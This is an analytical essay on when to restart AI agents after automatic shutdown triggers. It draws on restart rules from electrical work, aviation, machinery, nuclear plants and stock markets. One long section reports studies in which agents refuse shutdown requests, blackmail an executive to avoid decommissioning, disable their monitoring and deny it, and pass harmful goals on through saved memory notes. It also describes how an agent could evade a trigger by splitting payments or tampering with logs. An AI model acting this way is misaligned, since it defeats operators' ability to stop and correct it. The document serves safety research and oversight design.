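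The testers were not working on their own projects, and nothing had warned them of a fault. Someone investigating a known trip would probably do better, but no comparable measurement exists. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, above the 83% threshold, but Anthropic makes the checker and these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

An automatic inspection also has to find things that the original monitor would miss. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its sabotage monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half the attacks escaped every time, and only 8 were caught every time. If every attack had the same odds of escaping on each run, and the runs were independent, we would expect at most about three to escape all ten. Running the same check again mostly gives the same result, so a useful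 inspection needs different evidence, such as the supplier's own record of what it was owed.

### After a second trip

Suppose the operator resets the invoice agent without investigating and it trips again. Of the 90 faulty agents that tripped once, 81 will trip again if the fault is still there. Of the 999 sound agents that tripped once, about 10 will trip again, provided the new trip is independent of the old one. After the second trip, the probability of a real fault is therefore 81 out of 91, or 89%.

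After a second trip, another blind reset would cost about 45D on average, an inspection 4.7D and a permanent stop 0.11D. These costs favor a lockout after a second trip, even if the operator inspected and cleared the agent after the first. Such an inspection leaves 9 faulty agents among 1,008, and after a second independent trip the probability of a fault is 45%. A permanent stop then costs 0.55D, while a second inspection costs 2.4D, even if it is again 90% effective.

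The assumption that the trips are independent is weak. Suppose the trigger fired because a supplier sent an unusually large but legitimate batch of invoices. If the batch is still waiting after the reset, the agent will probably trip again for the same reason. If sound agents trip again 90% of the time after a first trip, the second trip adds no information and the probability stays at 8.3%. If they trip again half the time, the probability rises only to 14%.

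A lockout that counts trips works best when the causes of false trips are short-lived. If those causes persist, the lockout will shut out agents that are working properly, and the operator will come to resent it. Recording what set off each trip helps, because two trips from unrelated measurements are much stronger evidence of a real fault than two from the same spending limit. A persistent real fault could still cause repeated trips from the same measurement, so the operator cannot simply discount them.

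### The value of keeping the option to reset

A permanent stop prevents the operator from using anything they learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar problem about wild land, where development is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land if it stays wild. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less now than one who ignores that prospect, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

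Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In the invoice example, being able to inspect and reset lowers the average cost from 0.92D to 0.61D, so the option is worth about 0.30D per trip. If nobody will ever inspect the agent, and a blind reset is too dangerous, the option is worth nothing.

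The reasons for making a stop reversible don't justify restarting the agent quickly. A restarted agent can also do things that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting records. While the agent is paused, its operators can still choose to restart it or shut it down permanently, so they can keep it paused for as long as the delay is tolerable.

*Environmental Preservation* also assumes a simple choice between preserving and developing. *Information and the concept of option value* found that some conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. An operator can often restart an agent partially too, for example by letting it read invoices but not pay them. The partial restart produces evidence, so the operator can learn from it as well as from waiting.

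The larger assumption is that the operator will use the reset option well. If the operator sometimes resets without the required inspection, each lapse adds 3.5D to the loss, so the resettable stop's 0.30D advantage disappears once about 9% of trips go uninspected. At the lapse rates recorded among British train drivers, 4.4% to 8%, the resettable stop would be only slightly ahead.

### Giving up the choice in advance

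People sometimes do better with fewer options. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes someone who wants to sleep tonight, knows that the late film will be tempting, and so asks for a hotel room without a television. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The person will prefer the film when it is on, but wants to act on their present preference for sleep.

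An operator may intend to inspect every shutdown, then decide to reset without inspecting at 3 a.m. with customers waiting. Schelling identifies mandatory delay as the law's main protection against impulsive decisions. It works when the impulse passes before the wait ends. A one-hour delay before a reset would protect against a moment of panic, but not against a manager who applies pressure all week.

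Schelling also points out that a promise to oneself has no legal force, because the person who made it can always cancel it. An operator who sets a lockout and also holds the key can cancel it in the same way. It also isn't obvious that the earlier preference should prevail. Schelling admits that he writes only while awake, so his writing doesn't represent the self who would rather stay in bed. Similarly, the people who write restart rules aren't facing a queue of unpaid suppliers at the time, so they may set D too low.

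Giving the key to somebody else can also protect an operator from other people's demands. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that a negotiator can gain power by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. An operator who cannot reset the agent can more easily refuse an impatient sales director, but only if the director knows about the restriction. Otherwise the operator has given up flexibility for nothing. The director may also go straight to the keyholder, much as Schelling's house seller might pay a third party to release the buyer from a binding commitment. The key should therefore go to somebody the director cannot easily pressure.

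A rule can be better than case-by-case judgement even if the operator is calm, well informed and unselfish. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. Once houses are there, building dams to protect them is the sensible choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. Building the dams is right by the time the government decides, but people's expectation that it would do so has left everyone worse off.

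Something similar could happen with the invoice agent. If the sales team expects a reset whenever the agent trips on a busy day, it has little reason to pay for a backup. Suppose that without a backup, a permanent stop is ten times as costly. A permanent stop then averages 9.2D per trip, so a blind reset at 4.13D looks reasonable by comparison. If an inspection also became ten times as costly, that option would average 2.4D, which is still better than either but much worse than the original 0.61D.

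This argument applies only if other people anticipate the operator's decisions about resets and adapt to them, though they need not predict them perfectly. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and suggest making the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". Someone who wants the agent back may see every shutdown as an emergency, so that exception would need a narrow definition.

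A rule can limit discretion without destroying the agent, by setting a default and leaving some room for judgement. According to Axios, OpenAI staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### When the possible harm is unknown or unlimited

All these comparisons need a figure for L, which should be the average harm rather than the most likely harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a faulty invoice agent would do 5D of harm, and a 10% chance that it would do 1,000D because it has also leaked the company's bank credentials. The most likely harm, 5D, is below the 11D limit for a blind reset, but the average is 104.5D, which is above the 87D at which even a 90% inspection stops being worthwhile.

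The larger L is, the closer to perfect the inspection has to be. When L is 1,000D, resetting is better than a permanent stop only if the inspection finds more than 99% of real faults. If L has no limit and the inspection can miss even a few faults, leaving the agent off is always better by this calculation.

If the harm were unlimited, the company also should not have started the agent at all, because the trigger misses 10% of faults and about 1 in 10,000 sessions that never trip is therefore faulty. There is still a reason to treat a tripped agent more strictly. Even after passing an inspection that catches 90% of faults, it is about 88 times as likely to be faulty as one that has never tripped.

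The operator can often limit L before restarting. If the operator gives the invoice agent a new payment key capped at $20,000, the payments it could misdirect fall to 10D, and inspecting before a reset costs 0.28D on average. The cap doesn't limit harms that don't involve the payment key, such as leaked bank details, so the operator has to restrict the agent's access to bank details separately.

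## Does the prospect of a permanent stop change how an AI agent behaves?

Unlike a fuse, an AI agent can read a message announcing that it is about to be stopped, and its next action may depend on what it reads. One argument for making stops resettable is that agents may resist permanent stops more than temporary ones. This argument holds only if agents resist being stopped, permanence increases that resistance, the prospect of a restart reduces it, and the resistance could defeat the stop. Resuming the agent must also do less harm than the resistance would have done.

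### How often agents refuse to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven 2026 models on recorded programming sessions, inserting a request to stop into each session and recording the model's response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers.

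The signature check made a large difference. The researchers also ran a smaller test without it, and another in which they hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the agent had to read. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
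| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When Fable 5 could not verify requests, it went from perfect compliance to ignoring nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, but it also ignored almost all the fakes. Gemini obeyed nearly all requests, genuine or fake. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking. On Terminal-Bench 2, suspicion was the most common reason that non-compliant models gave.

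It doesn't explain everything, because on the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some were close to clerical errors, since in nearly a fifth of the failures on those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option. In others, the model put the task first. When a warning about its budget ended with an order to terminate, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

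Researchers have produced far higher rates of misbehaviour in scenarios designed to provoke it. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on thirteen models, in which some of the most capable usually carried on with an unfinished task despite a shutdown warning. In an Anthropic study that Perez summarises, leading models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, and blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) built 1,000 scenarios that threatened an agent's survival, and found misbehaviour in most of the models it tested.

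The rates are lower when the pressure is milder. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models simulated workplace situations in which nobody asked for anything harmful. The models took a risky action 15.8% of the time when the temptation was to resist a shutdown or restriction, compared with 26.0% when it was to save effort and 20.9% on average across all motives. When the risky action was blackmail, the rate was 0.3%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote a temptation and a risky option into every scenario. They do suggest that an agent is more likely to take a risky action to save effort than to resist a shutdown or restriction.

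Tests may also mispredict what agents do in deployment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it plays along with an obviously contrived plot. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The Terminal-Bench sessions scored 0.975 and the developers' sessions 0.788, about the same as genuine deployment transcripts (0.807). The 1.4% is therefore the most believable of the three figures, though it covers only programming, and the model being tested may notice signs of a test that the judges missed. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its situation was real, it took risky actions in 85 of 400 scenarios, compared with 75 when they told it the situation was simulated. The same model picked the risky action in only 13.5% of cases when it had to choose between two descriptions, so asking a model whether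 it would accept a shutdown is a poor substitute for testing what it does when someone tries to stop it.

### Does permanence make the resistance worse?

None of the six requests in the *ShutdownMod* experiment specifies whether the agent will run again, so the results cannot settle whether a permanent stop changes its behavior. In all three settings, models complied most often when the request stated that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. Cancelling the task removes an agent's reason to finish it, but not any reason to keep itself running, so this pattern hints at attachment to the task more than to survival.

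The most direct evidence comes from work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Thorstad describes. The team told three leading models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. All three complied, so the prospect of a permanent stop did not provoke resistance in this test. But resistance also vanished when the team simply explained how to comply, so the clearer instructions may have mattered more than the reason.

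Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, in fictional tests, argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it none. It objected most when the replacement did not share its values, which suggests that the permanence of the shutdown was not its only concern.

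The two findings are compatible if the model's behaviour depends on whether somebody else will carry on its work. Decision theory helps to show why. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thornley's first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, is that an agent that prefers what happens if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what happens after a shutdown will reliably cause it. The proof needs six conditions, most of which are standard consistency requirements such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

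A simplified version uses expected values. Let U be the value of running on, by the agent's own standards, and P the value of being stopped. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g, and if the agent interferes, that falls to f. The agent then gains

(g − f) × (U − P)

by interfering. Suppose running on is worth 100, and interfering cuts the chance of a stop from 90% to 10%:

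| Kind of stop | Value of being stopped (P) | Gain from interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and nobody finishes the work | 0 | 80 |
| A pause, after which the agent finishes late | 90 | 8 |
| Permanent, but a replacement finishes the work | 95 | 4 |

If the agent loses 20 by interfering, perhaps because interfering takes time from its task, it will resist only the first kind of stop. So permanence can make resistance worse. But an agent that cares only about the work has less reason to resist deletion with a good replacement than to resist a long pause. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, it will resist all three kinds of stop, because any gain above zero is enough. Making the stop resettable would then reduce its incentive to resist but not remove it.

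The more patient an agent is, the worse a permanent stop is for it compared with a pause, because it loses little from a delay but a great deal from losing its future. According to Perez, Thornley's three theorems together show that agents will often manipulate the button even when they lose something by doing so, and that patience, which makes an agent useful on long projects, can strengthen the incentive. A finite penalty for interfering isn't enough to prevent this, because a more valuable task can always outweigh it. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the designer must instead rank the stop command above every other objective.

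Thorstad doubts that the theorem describes a realistic agent. One of its conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes would mind disobeying them, much as a dog drops food it has found when told to, even though it would rather eat it. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which should make continuing look worse. That evidence is weaker when the trigger is automatic. In the invoice example, eleven trips in twelve were false, and an agent that knew this could conclude, like the freight driver at Purley, that the stop was probably a mistake.

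An agent with no preference about how long it runs would be indifferent to whether a stop was permanent. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pass up a longer game about half the time, however many extra coins it offers.

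### Would a promise to keep the model help?

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users are attached to particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and (most speculatively, in Anthropic's view) the models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and records its preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In the pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement.

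The promise makes retirement less final, but it doesn't guarantee a return to service. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception because paying users can still use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model.

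Anthropic's promise to save model weights changes very little for an agent whose shutdown trigger has fired. The shutdown ends one instance and doesn't endanger the weights, which thousands of other instances may be running on. The instance stands to lose its memory and its unfinished task, and the saved weights contain neither. Anthropic's announcement also includes no measurement of whether the promise changes how models behave.

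A promise to restart tripped agents would be more relevant, but the operator could not sensibly keep it. In the invoice example, a second independent trip raised the chance of a real fault to 89%, and a lockout is most valuable when a fault is that likely. A promise that covered such cases would oblige the operator to restart agents that were probably faulty, while one that excluded them would not reassure the agents most likely to be stopped permanently. The operator could make the promise and break it, but this would work only until agents learned of it from their instructions, their notes or published accounts.

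### What an agent can learn from being stopped

After a resettable stop, the agent runs again and may have learned something from the interruption, a problem that a single-use stop mostly avoids. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. In its summary of their paper, MIRI (2016), a research institute that studies AI risk, explains that an agent that keeps losing rewards to interruptions may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. An agent that gains from interruptions may learn to seek them.

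Whether the prospect of a stop changes an agent's behavior depends on how the agent learns. Suppose an agent can pay invoices one at a time, for a reward of 6, or in a batch, for a reward of 10. The trigger halts half of all batches, and a halted batch earns nothing. A method called Sarsa learns from what happened next, including the halts, so it values a batch at 5 and the agent switches to single payments. Another method, Q-learning, values each step by the best action that could follow, whether or not the agent got to take it. It still values a batch at 10, so the agent keeps starting batches as if there were no trigger.

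Orseau and Armstrong call an agent "safely interruptible" if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a modified Sarsa can have it too. In this example, the property means that the Q-learning agent earns 5 per job on average when it could have earned 6. The Sarsa agent's habit of avoiding the trigger is useful if large batches are dangerous. But if the danger lies in the total paid, the agent has learned to split the same payments into pieces too small to set off the trigger.

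The theory applies only partly to today's AI agents, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. A paused agent can learn from the interruption only through its conversation and saved notes, unless its developer later trains a model on the records. But the notes alone can cause the same fault after the agent resumes.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, ran pairs of sessions that shared a memory. In the first, the researchers gave the agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not carry out at the time. In the second, an agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task read any notes the first had left. The second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, and in 18% when they described only what the agent valued. It never did so in the control runs, where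 the first agent also had ordinary instructions.

The notes often still worked after many unrelated sessions. The researchers ran up to 100 such sessions between the first agent and the second, and in five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the second agent still carried out the goal about as often as at the start. In another case, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, which ended the effect. Changing the model did not reliably prevent the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one goal in 1 of 8 runs when it inherited its own notes, and in 5 of 8 when it inherited notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini.

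These rates show that resuming an agent with its memory intact can preserve the fault, even if the operator has corrected its instructions and replaced the model. Restoring an older copy of the memory helps only if that copy predates the harmful note, which the agent may have written many sessions before the trip. The rates don't show how often a real agent would leave such notes, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find the instructions that worked best. There was also no stop or alarm between the sessions.

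A single-use stop that destroys the instance but leaves a shared folder untouched could leave the fault where the replacement can find it. When the researchers removed the memory tool but left the agent's files in place, the first agent often wrote its goal in a file instead, and the second agent carried it out in 11% of runs. In the same set of tests, the rate was 71% with the memory tool and 34% when an AI auditor screened each memory note before it was saved.

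An operator could look for such a fault by running the saved agent in isolation, but would have to give it the chance to misbehave. In these experiments, the second agent attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs where the action was possible and in 32% of runs where it was not. The 72% rate is below the 83% detection rate that an inspection needed in the invoice example, though repeated runs would probably catch more. The operator would also have to check the agent's actions, not only its replies, because about half the agents that carried out the goal did not mention it to the user.

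### An agent whose goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI runs inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the AI break out and reach the switch. The AI therefore does its work until it can escape, and then turns itself off. If the worry were unrestricted internet access, for example, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it visits.

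Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. The AI might cause damage to ensure its shutdown, or create other AIs to keep it switched off. If its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown to finish its second goal. People might also come to depend on a system that one day reaches the switch and shuts itself down.

The argument for resettable stops is reversed for a system that aims to be off. Such a system has no reason to resist a permanent stop, but it may have a reason to resist being restarted, and the prospect of a reset might lead it to take precautions before it stops. Conitzer also worries that the people in charge might turn the system back on and strengthen the inner enclosure without studying how it got out, which would make the safeguard pointless.

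### Stopping an agent without its help

In most of these experiments, the researchers asked the agent to stop. An automatic trigger can instead revoke the agent's credentials, which works whatever the model outputs. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around. With such controls, the agent's objection cannot prevent the stop, so making the stop resettable to placate the agent gains nothing when the trigger fires.

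An agent's expectations can still affect its behavior before the trigger fires. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test. An agent could also keep its spending just below the limit, or tamper with the log that the trigger reads. In experiments that Perez cites, models disabled their own monitoring and then denied it. The operator therefore has to keep the trigger and its measurements out of the agent's reach too. No experiment described here measures whether agents tamper more often when they expect a permanent stop than when they expect a temporary one.

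Handing over an agent's unfinished work is also a way to weaken its incentive to avoid being stopped, and is easier than promising a restart. When models explained why they had not stopped, they often mentioned work they had not finished or submitted. A conventional program can save this work as the agent produces it and pass it to a person or another agent after the trigger fires. Someone would have to check the work first, since it may contain the fault, but the handover is possible even if the stopped agent never runs again.

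## What do other industries require before a tripped system restarts?

Electricians, pilots, factory engineers, reactor operators and stock exchanges all have rules for restarting a system that has stopped automatically. The rules differ in who may restart it, what evidence that person needs, how many repeat trips are acceptable and whether the system may restart itself.

### A new fuse counts as a reset

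In American workplaces, 29 CFR 1910.334(b)(2) prohibits restoring power after a breaker trips or a fuse blows until somebody has determined that it is safe. It also prohibits repeatedly switching a breaker back on or repeatedly restoring power through new fuses, so the same restart rule applies to both devices.

The rule makes an exception for overloads. OSHA (2001), the federal agency that enforces the rule, explained the exception in a letter to a consultant. An unqualified employee who can verify that an overload caused the trip may reset the breaker or replace the fuse once, provided this doesn't expose them to live parts above 50 volts. If the circuit trips again, a qualified person must examine and repair it before anyone restores the power. A foreman needs the same electrical training as anyone else before troubleshooting a live circuit above 50 volts.

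The limit of one reset is consistent with the invoice agent example, where a second independent trip raised the chance of a real fault from 8% to 89%. The ban on repeated new fuses would carry over to agents if launching an identical instance counted as a reset, because a second trip would then count against the task, however many instances had worked on it. The comparison is imperfect because a new fuse goes into the same holder on the same circuit, whereas an operator can move an agent to another server under a new name and key. Somebody therefore has to define in advance what counts as the same agent.

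### Resetting a breaker in flight

Because a flight crew cannot call for repairs in the air, the design rule for American airliners, 14 CFR 25.1357, requires that the crew can readily reset a breaker or replace a fuse in flight if doing so is essential to safety. If the crew can reach the fuses, the aircraft must carry spares equal to at least half the number of each rating in use. *Circuit Protective Devices* (2007), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, interprets the rule to mean that a seated crew member must be able to reach these breakers and fuses.

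Self-resetting breakers are acceptable only when built into the equipment they protect, and only if another device protects the cable that feeds it. For smaller helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Circuit protective devices* requires a manual operation to restore service after a trip.

Crews are supposed to use this access rarely. In its 2007 guidance, the FAA warned that resets in flight can start fires, and that they often fail because most trips come from faults that need a mechanic, though it published no percentage. In the invoice example, by contrast, eleven of twelve trips were false.

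Aviation regulators have disagreed about whether to limit the number of times a tripped circuit breaker may be reset. An internal FAA memorandum of 1986 proposed that flight manuals allow at most one reset, and only for essential equipment, but the agency left that limit out of its 1988 guidance (Aviation Today, 2000). The European regulator's *Resetting Tripped Circuit Breakers* (EASA, 2009) later recommended a similar limit of one attempt, and only when continued safe flight and landing require it. EASA also criticises the old habit of resetting every tripped breaker once, because damage to wiring accumulates and cutting the power only pauses it.

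American guidance relies on the captain's judgement instead. The FAA's *AC 120-80B* (2022), a draft circular on in-flight fires, advises crews to leave a tripped breaker alone unless an approved manual gives an explicit procedure or the captain considers a reset "absolutely necessary for the safe completion of the flight". The draft also recommends a detailed log entry for the mechanics, and warns that several breakers tripping together may indicate hidden damage in a place they share. A hidden fire may leave the crew as little as 15 to 20 minutes to land. The final version is *Firefighting of General and High-Energy In-Flight Fires* (2023).

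The captain's exception applies only in flight. On the ground, EASA advises crews to reset a tripped breaker only in coordination with maintenance technicians and after somebody has identified the cause. Nobody identified the cause of the radar problem in NASCAR's Cessna.

An operator who restarts an agent because customers are waiting is claiming something like the captain's exception. A captain cannot stop the aircraft in mid-air to investigate, but most agents can stay paused while somebody reads the logs.

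### Resetting a machine without starting it

International machinery standards treat resetting and restarting as separate acts. Under ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops, the stop command stays in force until a person releases the button that was pressed. Releasing the button permits a restart but must not itself start the machine.

ISO 13849-1 covers stops triggered by guards, light curtains and similar safeguards. Its 2015 edition requires a separate manual reset control, placed outside the danger zone where the operator can see that nobody is inside. The reset works only if all the safeguards are operating. It takes effect when the operator lets go of the button, so taping the button down does not keep the machine reset. The operator must then give a separate start command. A machine may restart automatically only if no hazardous situation can exist.

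These standards do not require anyone to explain why a guard opened. The danger is that someone may be within reach of the machine, which the operator can usually check by looking. On the Therac-25, one key both cleared the pause and resumed treatment, and the operator at Tyler could not see the patient.

An AI agent has no physical danger zone to inspect, so checking that it is safe to restart means reading its pending requests, scheduled tasks and permissions. The two-step restart, in which clearing the stop and resuming work take separate commands, still suits agents well. For example, clearing the stop on an invoice agent could leave its queued payments on hold until someone has read the list and given a second command to release them.

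### A reactor that restarted with a broken stop

The reactors at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shut down when control rods drop into the core. At Salem Unit 1, the power that held the rods up passed through two breakers in series, so opening either one should have dropped them. The automatic system opened the breakers by cutting the voltage to a latching device on each, the undervoltage trip attachment. The manual switch did the same, but also energised a second device, the shunt trip coil.

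On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up, at 20% power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators were already shutting the reactor down by hand because of an electrical failure, and their manual trip worked about three seconds later. Because the manual trip came so soon after, investigators concentrated on the reasons for it and missed the automatic system's failure, according to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

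Three days later, the plant was restarting and at 12% power when both breakers failed again. This time the operators took about 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. They neither understood nor trusted the indicator lights, and took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), an NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to reread the computer printout from 22 February, which contained a record of the first failure.

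The NRC's analysts later estimated a 0.46% chance of core damage from the two events together. Their standard model made no special allowance for the low power, so the estimate may be too high.

Salem's staff reviewed the first shutdown before restarting, which was more careful than pressing the Therac-25's P key. They had no formal review procedure, and they established why the operators had stopped the reactor but did not check whether the automatic stop had worked. There had been warnings, since a breaker of the same type had failed at Unit 2 in August 1982 and another on 6 January 1983. The plant had never had a preventive maintenance programme for these breakers.

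The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983) asked the operators of every American power reactor to show that, before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, they would fully understand its causes and how the safety equipment had responded. Plants also had to be able to record and recall the data needed for that diagnosis, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*.

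The NRC's staff then drew up guidelines from the best of the operators' replies. Under the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, a plant may restart once its review team has established that:

- it knows the root cause and the sequence of events;
- staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause;
- the major safety systems responded within their specified limits;
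- the review has not revealed a new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs much more often than expected.

Two people have to agree before a tripped nuclear reactor restarts. One is a manager, at shift-supervisor level or above, who holds or has held a senior operator's licence for the plant. The other is an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves when something goes wrong. If either objects, the reactor stays off until an independent committee has reviewed the trip. Staff must also preserve the physical evidence that an independent review would need.

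A reactor can be allowed to restart even if the cause of its shutdown remains unknown. Under Salem's new procedure, the operations manager could authorise a restart if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked. Otherwise, the decision moved up to the plant's general manager, after staff had investigated further and a review committee had considered the results. The NRC asked why the general manager didn't decide every time, and the company replied that the general manager would know about each event and could overrule the operations manager.

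Before Salem restarted, the company fitted new trip attachments, which the manufacturer tested 25 times and the company tested ten more times after installation. The NRC was less satisfied with the retraining. Only one of the five operators whose written tests it sampled had listed the seven steps for a manual trip without error, so it asked for practice in the control room. NRC staff allowed the restart after concluding that the company had identified and resolved the underlying causes. The agency also required reactors of this type to energise the shunt trip coil automatically, which gave each breaker a second way to open. Salem's second breaker had not helped because it had the same weakness as the first.

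The company that wants to restart the reactor carries out most post-trip reviews itself. After a longer shutdown over safety or management problems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require its own approval. *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined one such shutdown at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It found that the NRC had approved the company's plan and carried out several inspections, but had no set criteria for what either the NRC or the company should do. Under a later NRC manual chapter, a senior NRC official decides whether a restart needs this oversight and, if so, appoints a panel.

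An AI agent's operator could adopt Salem's extra check directly. After a trip, they would check when the payment service actually began refusing the agent's revoked key and what got through before then. The requirement to find a root cause is harder to transfer. An engineer can identify and replace a sticking latch, but if a language model makes a bad choice on one run in a thousand, there may be no single faulty part.

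### Power lines that switch themselves back on

Many overhead power lines have a recloser, a breaker that restores power by itself after a preset delay. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* explains that if the fault is still there, the recloser opens again and repeats the cycle a set number of times before locking out. Retrying makes sense because many faults on these lines are brief. Lightning may start an arc across an insulator, or a branch may touch a wire and fall away. Once the power is off, the arc goes out and the line is usable again.

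Engineers commonly estimate that 70% to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary. In 1982, the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse published more detailed figures for a utility in an area with a lot of lightning. The last column here is calculated from those figures.

| Attempt | Delay before it | Share of all faults cleared | Success rate of this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Almost none | 83.25% | 83% |
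| Second | 15 to 45 seconds | 10.05% | 60% |
| Third | 120 seconds | 1.42% | 21% |
| Lockout | – | 5.28% not cleared | – |

Each failed attempt to reclose a circuit makes it more likely that the fault is lasting, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. Faults on underground cables are rarely brief because damaged insulation does not heal, and utilities generally don't use automatic reclosing on these cables.

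Utilities also turn off the retries when a live wire would be especially dangerous. US rules require crews to disable automatic reclosing, where the equipment allows it, while they install or remove wires above live lines of more than 600 volts.

Fire is the other main reason, because every retry can produce more sparks if a wire has fallen on dry grass. On 7 February 2009, bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria killed 173 people. The royal commission that investigated them found that failed electrical equipment had caused five of the 11 major fires that began that day, including the Kilmore East fire, which killed 119 people. It recommended disabling reclosers on rural single-wire lines for the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season. For 22,000-volt lines, it recommended allowing only one retry on days when the authorities had banned all outdoor fires.

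In California, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) went further by setting equipment in fire-prone areas to cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault and leave it off until a crew had inspected the line. The company reported 68% fewer ignitions in 2022 than its average for 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for weather. That figure doesn't isolate the benefit of stopping retries, because the equipment also tripped faster and PG&E had already restricted reclosing in earlier fire seasons.

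A software circuit breaker, like a recloser on a power line, retries on the assumption that the fault has probably cleared. Utilities have decades of fault records to support that assumption. An operator of AI agents would need similar records of how often a tripped agent runs properly after a restart. A clean run would also be weaker evidence than a power line that stays on, because a faulty agent may work normally for days, while a short circuit shows up immediately.

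### Market halts that end on a timer

American stock exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. Trading can resume without anyone showing that the cause of the fall has gone away. The pause is meant to give traders time to absorb news and find buyers.

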